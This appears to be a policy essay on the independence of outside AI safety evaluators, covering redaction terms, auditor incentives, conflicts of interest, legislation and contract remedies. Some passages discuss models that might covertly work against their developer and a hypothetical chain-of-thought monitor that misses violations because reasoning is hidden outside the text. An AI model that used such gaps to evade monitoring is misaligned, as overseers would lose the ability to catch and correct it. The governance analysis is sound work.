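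Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its publication rights, because METR can publish its conclusions, while the law generally keeps American bank examiners' reports confidential. Access also differs in that the examiners have a legal right to enter, whereas METR needs Anthropic's consent.

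### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is building a system of three tiers, which Reuters and Infobae describe as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public | None named |
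| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

Publication rights change most between the first and second tiers. First-tier evaluators see the fewest secrets, yet only they need permission to publish. The tiers therefore reflect how far Anthropic trusts an evaluator as well as how much the evaluator could reveal. SecureBio's subject may be a special case, since detailed findings about biological weapons could be dangerous. But a redaction category for such details would address that danger without giving Anthropic control over the rest of the report.

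### The negotiations before the announcement

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

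Contracts already in use may be stricter than the public statements. One that Reuters saw can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract with such a clause also defines everything the evaluator learns on site as confidential, the developer can veto publication of any of it.

Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently shifted by 8 October, according to one person familiar with them. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It is unclear whether METR's proposal influenced those terms, since the talks had reportedly shifted before METR published it.

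Anthropic told Reuters that the account that it sought significant control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. Both accounts may be partly right, because new evaluators still need Anthropic's approval for their reports.

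METR got the openness it had asked for, and has said that its report will describe the limits of its work. But press accounts of the arrangement mention no deadline for Anthropic to request redactions. Without a deadline, a developer could hold up a report for months by reviewing it slowly. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would be impossible if each review took that long. The contract could give the developer ten working days to request redactions and let the evaluator publish after that.

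### OpenAI's terms since November

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developer.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
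- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the publication terms that Apollo disclosed. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

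| Subject | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer may redact | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information |
| What the evaluator may say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How the redaction affects the conclusions |
| What employees say | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with listed exceptions | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |

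Anthropic's right to redact depends on the subject of a passage, which an outsider could check. OpenAI's covers confidential information in general, and the limit on it depends partly on why the company wants the passage removed. That limit has the same weakness as Burton's test of good faith, because a developer can nearly always point to a real secret in a passage that also embarrasses it.

Under the rule on employees' statements, OpenAI can keep a statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, whereas a developer that wants a passage redacted has to ask for its removal. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor one weekend and no log records it, Apollo cannot report the switch-off unless OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that it declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

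Employees can misremember or repeat rumours, which is a reason for the rule. But an evaluator could address this by labelling their statements as unconfirmed and publishing the developer's reply beside them.

OpenAI said the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but does not say how developers should arrange it. thezvi finds this plausible but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, can speak only to certain people, and will not check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

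The agreements are short pilots, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. But a short engagement doesn't easily justify a ban on publishing results about internal models. The models in the Hugging Face break-in were running in internal tests, so a rule like Transluce's could stop an evaluator from publishing findings about a similar danger.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

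Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

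Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned that employees would now fear raising concerns or working closely with such groups.

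The public statements do not show which side is right. Both accounts involve information and outside organisations, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information. The researchers can hardly disprove the accusation, because they say they never received its details.

Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far OpenAI has not ended the relationship. METR published a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, and its new agreement followed in November. The effect on staff is harder to measure, because an employee who decides not to mention a problem leaves no record.

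An evaluation agreement can reduce this risk even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who answer an evaluator's questions have to decide every day what to share. If the agreement lists the forbidden subjects, like the exceptions in Anthropic's arrangement, honest employees know what they can't share, and it is harder to claim a breach that didn't happen. The developer could also promise not to punish staff for sharing anything not on the list. Employees are not parties to the agreement, so it should state that they may enforce this promise themselves.

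Private interviews would help too. The developers reportedly considered having a company representative sit in on every conversation, and a nervous employee would probably say less with one present.

### Why public objection is only a partial check

Anthropic's list of redaction categories is fixed in advance, so the company cannot add a category after reading a damaging draft. However, Anthropic appears to decide whether a particular passage falls into a listed category. METR's right to object discourages Anthropic from misusing this discretion.

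How much a redaction costs the developer depends on how freely the evaluator objects. Suppose that ten of 100 redactions hide embarrassing facts that don't fit any category allowed for redaction. Publishing one of those facts would cost the developer $10 million in lost business. If readers see only the redaction, they reduce their business in proportion to how likely they think the redaction is to be improper.

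| | Evaluator that objects freely | Evaluator that fears losing access |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 10 improper redactions | 8 | 2 |
| Objections to the 90 proper redactions | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that a disputed redaction is improper | 67% | 67% |
| Chance that an undisputed redaction is improper | 2% | 8% |
| Developer's average saving from an improper redaction | $4.6 million | $8.0 million |

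An objection from the cautious evaluator is as credible as one from the bold evaluator, but the cautious evaluator's silence is less reassuring. Even with the bold evaluator, an improper redaction spares the developer nearly half the loss that publication would have caused, because readers never learn the redacted content.

A developer gains much less from improper redaction if it cannot redact the conclusion. If the conclusion alone accounts for 70% of the lost business, improperly redacting the supporting facts saves the developer only $1.4 million with the bold evaluator and $2.4 million with the cautious one. In this example, protecting the conclusion helps more than making the evaluator bolder. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether each redaction is material to the report's conclusions.

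### An architectural detail that explains a danger

Redaction is hardest to judge when a trade secret also explains a model's behaviour. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and, in testing, misses 60 of the 200 times the model breaks a rule. The evaluator traces the failure to the model's architecture, which lets the model carry part of its reasoning forward as numbers that never appear in the text. That feature is also a trade secret, because it makes the model faster than its competitors.

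If the evaluator is not allowed to examine the architecture, it can report that the monitor misses 30% of violations but may never learn why. The right to object to redactions doesn't help, because there is nothing to redact. The evaluator can only say that it was denied access, and readers cannot tell whether a better monitor would solve the problem.

If the evaluator may see the architecture but not publish it, its draft might make three points:

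- The monitor misses 30% of violations.
- The cause is a particular design feature, which the draft describes.
- No monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning can fix the problem.

The first point contains no architectural detail, and the second clearly does. The parties would dispute the third, because a competitor could work out from it that the model does some of its reasoning outside the text, but it is also what the public most needs to know. I expect a developer would read "details of model architecture" as including anything that lets a reader infer the design, while the evaluator would say that a consequence of the design is not a detail of it.

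The evaluator could publicly object to the removal of the third point, but fully explaining its objection would reveal the secret. Even the statement "Anthropic removed the reason why this monitor cannot work" would reveal most of the redacted sentence. The ban on revealing redacted information therefore weakens the right to object exactly when the redacted fact is most important.

The parties can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing at signing which findings the developer can never redact. The contract could always let the evaluator publish how often a dangerous behaviour occurs, whether the evaluator knows the cause, whether an available safeguard fixes it, and whether other models are likely to have the same problem. The developer could then redact the description of the feature but not the warning. It would still lose a little secrecy, which a useful report requires.

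The unredacted passage should also go to someone who can act on it. Charnock and colleagues suggest escalating serious concerns to an oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and in some cases to government. If the developer redacts a passage for security rather than competitive reasons, the redaction can have an end date. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A flaw built into a model's architecture may take longer to fix, so the parties could let an expert extend the period.

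### The case for the developer's review

Developers have reason to worry about leaks, because an embedded evaluator may learn secrets unrelated to its task and evaluators are targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) states that outside experts advise it on security, that it runs tests and audits at least once a year, and that it automatically escalates alerts left unresolved for twelve hours.

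However, the power to approve reports does little to prevent these leaks, because a researcher who joins a competitor can take a secret along without publishing anything. The security rules for on-site work and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival address that danger more directly. Any ban on working at two developers at once should apply to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not be embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other evaluators could take its place.

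The developer's review also catches mistakes, but a right to comment is enough for that. The developer can point out an error, and the evaluator can either correct it or, if it disagrees, publish the objection.

The better argument for requiring the developer's approval applies to new evaluators, because the developer cannot know whether they will recognise a dangerous detail or handle a draft securely. Requiring approval during a first, narrow engagement is reasonable, but it distorts what the public sees. Suppose a developer has 20 such reviews, 12 of them favourable, and approves all 12 but only four of the other eight. Then 75% of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60% of all the reviews. The developer could limit the distortion by announcing each review when it starts and no longer requiring approval after an evaluator has completed one or two satisfactory engagements.

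### The case against it

Critics also argue that a developer can influence a report without formal control over it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face report offers some support for this. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

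Even if a contract bars the developer from vetoing publication, the evaluator could still lose access after an unwelcome report. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period would help more, because the evaluator could publish such a report without losing the rest of the engagement. It would still have to consider how the report might affect its chances of renewal.

The record so far is the best reply to the critics. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. METR's Lucas Sato listed what the organization had redacted from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google,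 Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

These statements come from people who had seen the hidden material, so they are better evidence than an outsider's suspicion. But almost all of them come from one organisation that depends on developers for access, and most predate the embedded arrangements, in which evaluators see far more that a developer might want to hide.

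Checking redactions also misses evidence that a developer leaves out of its own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. The report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out. METR can now write its own report on Anthropic, which reduces the problem. For reviews of a developer's own report, the contract should require the developer to list the private evidence behind each major claim and let the evaluator say which items the public should see.

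## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator that is free to publish everything it finds may still soften its report. In most industries, the company under audit picks and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the report.

### When honest reporting pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. Reporting it raises the chance of losing the client by d, and the client is worth V in future profit. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a chance c that someone catches the false report, and the auditor then loses B in fines, damages and other business. Honest reporting pays when

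cB ≥ dV

If V is $5 million and d is 40%, an honest report costs the auditor $2 million on average. To offset that cost, B must be at least $20 million if a false report has a 10% chance of discovery, or $4 million if the chance is 50%.

Raising the penalty works only up to a point, because an auditor cannot lose more than it has. A small firm with $3 million at stake would need to face a 67% chance of being caught, however large the nominal fine. Reducing d may be easier. If a contract guaranteeing the auditor several years of work lowers d to 10%, a $5 million penalty is enough even at a 10% chance of discovery.

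A developer that chooses its auditor can also get a more favorable report even when every auditor is honest. If three honest auditors use methods that would reveal a certain fault 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, a developer that knows this hires the third. Penalties for dishonest reporting would not prevent this, because the third auditor reports everything it finds. Picking one of the three at random would raise the chance of finding the fault from 40% to 67%.

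### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best test of these ideas comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly chose about half of 473 factories and changed how the audit system worked for them.

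Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. For the factories in the new system, the researchers made four changes over two years:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
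- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of those factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, often only just within it.

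The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher readings under the new one, so the drop did not come from auditors becoming more honest. At least in Gujarat, different incentives were enough to change what auditors reported. This is some evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues take from earlier research, that auditors who are close to a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial.

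Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% for factories just over the limit. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

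The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the engineers doing the back-checks began colluding with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

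An AI auditor paid by the developer it audits has the same conflict of interest as a pollution auditor paid by the plant it inspects. A flat fee from a central fund works the same way for both. The fee has to cover the cost of a thorough audit, though, or the auditor will skip work even with nothing to gain from pleasing the client.

Random assignment is harder to apply to AI audits. Gujarat had 34 audit firms to choose from in the second year, while only a few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. Each has its own speciality, so a group that studies biological weapons cannot take over a review of training records. But much of the benefit comes from preventing the company from choosing or dismissing its auditor, which an outside body can do by appointing the auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business,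 as it would at an AI developer.

Having few auditors could help. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have better reasons to protect their reputations, though they add that American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight. A developer that must have an audit also can't easily dismiss one of the three organisations able to do it, but if audits are voluntary, it can go without one.

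The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI audits is in measurement. The auditors and engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, but AI evaluation has no such settled method. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing several agents together.

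Suppose a second evaluator re-examines 20% of an auditor's conclusions and recognises 90% of the false ones it checks. The chance of catching a false report is then 18%, and the penalty in the earlier example must be $11 million. If AI measurements are so uncertain that the evaluator recognises only 30%, the chance falls to 6% and the penalty must rise to $33 million.

More testing would solve part of this problem. Suppose an auditor reports that a model broke a rule in 4 of 200 runs, and a second evaluator does another 200 runs and counts 10. More than one time in ten, two honest evaluators would differ by at least that much by chance. If they each did 2,000 runs and counted 40 and 100, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But more runs don't help if the two disagree about what counts as breaking the rule. To check for that, the auditor would have to save its transcripts so that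 the second evaluator could score the same runs.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky for the same reason. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched a reliable one. But an AI auditor paid for matching a second evaluator's opinion would earn the most by predicting what that evaluator expects, and might leave out a real but surprising finding. It seems better to pay for complete records that someone else can check.

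Finally, an accurate report has to reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A voluntary AI audit may carry no such penalty. In that case, the public would learn more from better auditing, but the model would not necessarily become safer.

### Accenture's work for Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

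Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work but says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Both companies may also work with others, so Accenture could evaluate OpenAI and Anthropic could add other evaluators, as it did with METR a month later.

The direct fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than the money Accenture makes by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. Under a partnership announced in December 2025, the two companies run a joint business group and planned training on Claude for 30,000 people. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture announced a security product built on Claude in March and had forecast that its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more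 than double within a year.

V should include all of this business. Suppose the evaluation contract is worth $5 million to the auditor, as before, and the wider partnership is worth $50 million. If a damaging report added a 10% chance of ending that partnership, the auditor's expected loss from reporting honestly would rise from $2 million to $7 million. With a 50% chance of discovery, the penalty needed to deter a dishonest report would rise from $4 million to $14 million.

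Accenture sells Claude-based services, so a report that frightened its clients would also hurt Accenture directly, even if Anthropic took the report well. A separate fee or a promise from Anthropic not to retaliate would not remove that conflict.

On the other hand, Accenture has much more to lose than a small evaluator. Governments and banks hire it, and they might stop if they learned that it had hidden a dangerous fault. Whether this keeps it honest depends on the chance of discovery, and concern for reputation has not always kept accounting firms honest. Arthur Andersen had one of the best reputations in accounting, but it approved accounts that hid the energy company Enron's debts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services to the company. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to companies they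 audit.

### Evaluators that take no fee

METR relies on donors, takes no payment from developers, and refuses money from AI companies' executives. Critics still question its independence. The Straits Times reports that one of them, former White House adviser David Sacks, has pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR can still lose its access, so V for METR is the value of being given access again. Developers can also influence an unpaid assessment. When METR studied whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR disclosed this, so readers could at least take it into account.

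An evaluator that relies on donations might also feel pressure to avoid good news, because people who give to AI safety organisations are often worried about AI and could lose interest after a run of reassuring reports. The same formula applies, with d as the added chance of losing a donor after good news. Funding from several sources with different views would reduce this pressure, as would grants that last longer than any one evaluation.

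A developer can also influence an evaluator by choosing the people who do the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside teams it invited in November. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the article's judgement of these terms deserves some caution.

OpenAI has a fair reason to screen people who will see its secrets. It could check their backgrounds against a published list of grounds for refusal, such as a recent job at a competitor. An unlimited right of approval also lets it refuse a researcher for having written a harsh report elsewhere.

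### What the open letter asked for

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions. The evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, should have no other significant business with one, and should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

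Accenture seems to fail the second condition, but nobody has reported that its fee depends on its findings, and Anthropic does not own it. METR appears to meet all three conditions. The letter does not rule out payment by the developer, so a company that did nothing but audit AI models for a fixed fee could also qualify.

That makes the letter's minimum weaker than the Gujarat reform. Banning other business reduces V, and banning contingent fees stops the crudest kind of bribery. But under these rules a developer could still choose a lenient auditor, pay it directly, and replace it after one unfavorable report. Even an auditor on a flat fee would have a reason to please the developer, which decides whether to hire it again next year.

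### Evaluators are scarce, and someone has to pay them

Developers can reply that they have little choice but to pay for audits themselves. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Most evaluators are small nonprofits, and governments have not offered to fund them on the scale that developers now want, so many audits will not happen if developers are barred from paying for them.

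Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit costs several million dollars a year. At $5 million each, audits of six large developers would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic's share would be less than 0.01% of its annualised revenue in October. The developers could pay into a shared fund in proportion to their size, and an outside board could hire the auditors. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could withhold payment from its own auditor.

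After a boiler explosion in Mannheim in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded a joint association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recommends as a model. The insurance matters because an inspector that has to pay for explosions has a strong reason to find defects. A fund that only pays for AI audits lacks that incentive. If the developers governed the fund as well as paying for it, its auditors could fail the open letter's first condition.

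The shortage of experienced evaluators is a better argument for accepting some conflicts of interest. Suppose an experienced evaluator with commercial ties finds a serious fault 80% of the time and reports 70% of what it finds, so the public hears about the fault 56% of the time. An independent newcomer reports everything it finds but finds the fault only 40% of the time. The experienced evaluator is more useful as long as it reports more than half of what it finds.

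But this comparison leaves out the auditor's reputation. People will trust a clean report more if it comes from a famous firm, so a fault the firm hides may do more damage than one a newcomer misses. The developer could use both, with the experienced evaluator running the tests and the newcomer checking that the report includes everything in the records. Checking the report takes less expertise, and it also trains the newcomer, which is the only lasting way to end the shortage of evaluators.

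### What Illinois law now requires

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires an annual independent audit of "large frontier developers", meaning those with revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

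The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards are still being written for AI safety, and until they exist, the auditor and the developer will largely decide what the phrase means.

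According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor and the developer cannot have any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the material it reasonably needs. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

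Accenture's position under these rules would be debatable. Its joint business group with Anthropic looks like a financial interest beyond the audit fee, but Accenture could answer that it earns its money from its own clients and holds no stake in Anthropic. This will matter in 2028 if Anthropic wants its embedded evaluator to carry out the required audit as well.

The developer still hires the auditor. None of these law firms mentions a limit on how long an auditor may serve, a rule against dismissing one after a bad report, or a second auditor who checks the first. In the formula, Illinois has reduced V by banning other financial ties. It has done little about d, the chance that the auditor loses its client for being honest, or about c, the chance that dishonesty is discovered.

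### California and the European Union

In July 2026, neither California nor New York required independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted. California has since enacted two bills on such audits, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both changed in the legislature, so their 2025 drafts show the general approach but not the final rules.

Under an early draft of SB 813, audits were voluntary, but a developer with a certified AI model would have a defence if someone sued it over harm the model caused. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify models, after considering whether each body was independent enough of the AI industry. The defence could again lead developers to choose whichever approved body certified models most easily. The main protection against this was the attorney general's power to withdraw approval.

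The 2025 draft of AB 1405 required anyone who carried out an AI audit mandated by state law to register with a state agency, and it let the public report misconduct by registered auditors. A register like this can raise both c and B, because complaints about different audits reach the same agency and future clients can look them up.

The European Union relies on a code of practice that developers may sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The safety chapter, published in July 2025, applies to signatories whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test these models. The code exempts a model if it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

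This second exception explicitly allows for a shortage of evaluators, which the accounts of the Illinois law don't mention. It could also reward a half-hearted search. A developer might offer a low fee and poor access, receive no suitable applications, and test the model itself. To limit this, the code requires the developer to treat the missing evaluation as an added source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

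| | Who is covered | Who does the work | Independence rules | Dates | Left to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A competent third party hired by the developer | No financial interest except the fee, which cannot depend on the result | Law from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Choice of auditor, size of fee, length of appointment |
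| California SB 813, early draft | Developers that seek certification | Private bodies approved by the attorney general | Attorney general assesses each body's independence from industry | Set in the final law | Whether to seek certification, and from whom |
| California AB 1405, 2025 draft | Companies that another state law requires to have an AI audit | Auditors registered with the state | Registration and public reporting of misconduct | Registration from January 2027 in the draft | Choice of auditor and fee |
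| EU code of practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be independent, but the code does not settle who pays | Published July 2025, fines possible from August 2026 | Choice of evaluator, fee, much of the scope |

### Terms that a contract can add

The laws leave the developer's power to choose and replace its auditor largely intact, but a developer can give up that power by contract. It could agree to these terms:

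- An outside body picks the auditor from a list of qualified organisations. The appointment lasts three years and cannot be renewed.
- The developer pays the whole three-year fee at the start into an account that it does not control.
- The developer may end the appointment early only for a listed reason, such as a security breach, and only if a named expert confirms it.
- The auditor and its parent company do no other business with the developer during the appointment or for a year afterwards.
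- A second evaluator, also chosen by the outside body, re-examines a random fifth of the conclusions using the saved evidence.

Under these terms, the auditor could not lose this client by reporting honestly, so d for the client would be close to zero. A three-year appointment also gives the auditor time to learn how the developer works, though the next auditor has to start again. With only a few qualified organisations, the outside body may have to reappoint an earlier auditor after one term away, which would give that auditor some reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

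If other developers can still choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable, and an auditor might build one where they can see it, even at the developer that agreed to the strictest terms. Duflo and colleagues point out that back-checks alone are a weak incentive for an auditor that hopes its leniency will attract other clients. One developer's contract can't remove that hope, which would take a rule that covers all developers or a shared fund that most of them join.

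## Remedies, liability and reputation

If a developer accepted the terms proposed so far and then broke one, the other party would need a remedy, meaning something a court, an arbitrator or the contract gives it after a breach. Contract remedies mostly compensate the parties for their own losses, but a broken safety promise usually hurts somebody outside the contract.

### What each remedy requires

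Suppose a developer promises an evaluator 20 days of testing before it releases a model, then releases the model on day 12. To win damages, the evaluator has to prove that the developer breached the contract and that the breach caused the evaluator a loss. The release date proves the breach. But an evaluator that takes no fee has lost almost nothing, and if criminals later misuse the model, the loss falls on their victims.

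When one party breaches a compute contract, the other usually bears the loss. If a provider wrongly cuts off service, the developer loses sales but may struggle to prove how much they were worth. In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft. Since then, claimants have recovered only losses that the parties could have foreseen at signing. American courts also require reasonable certainty about the amount. A developer whose unreleased model might have earned $200 million or $2 billion can hardly show its losses with that certainty, and many commercial contracts exclude lost profits anyway.

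The parties can avoid this difficulty by agreeing in advance on a sum for each breach, so that the claimant has to prove only the breach. American courts refuse to enforce the sum if it is a penalty. To decide whether it is, they compare it with the expected or actual loss and consider how hard the loss is to prove. Uncertainty about a model's capabilities can therefore help justify the agreed sum. But a promise to pay an evaluator $50 million would still look like a penalty if the evaluator could never lose that much.

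English law is more flexible. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the driver had caused no measurable loss. The court found that the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and that the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. An evaluator could argue that it has a similar interest in finishing its tests before the public uses the model.

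A court order to delay the release would be more useful than money. To get one, the evaluator would have to show that damages are inadequate, and American courts usually also ask whether the evaluator itself would suffer irreparable harm. The order also has to be clear enough for a court to supervise. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket keep trading at a loss, partly because courts might have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was complying. A judge can much more easily order a developer not to release a model before 5 June than to "maintain adequate safeguards".

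American federal courts also normally require a claimant seeking a temporary order to put up security for the other side's losses in case the order proves wrong. If a delay costs a developer $2 million a week and the case takes ten weeks, an evaluator might need to put up $20 million. Few nonprofits could do that, especially when experts disagree about how dangerous the model is.

An evaluator or a computing provider can terminate its contract without going to court first. But if it leaves because it believes a model is dangerous, and a court later finds that the other party committed no serious breach, it is itself in breach. An evaluator's departure also ends the testing, though the evaluator can warn the public if the contract lets it explain why it left.

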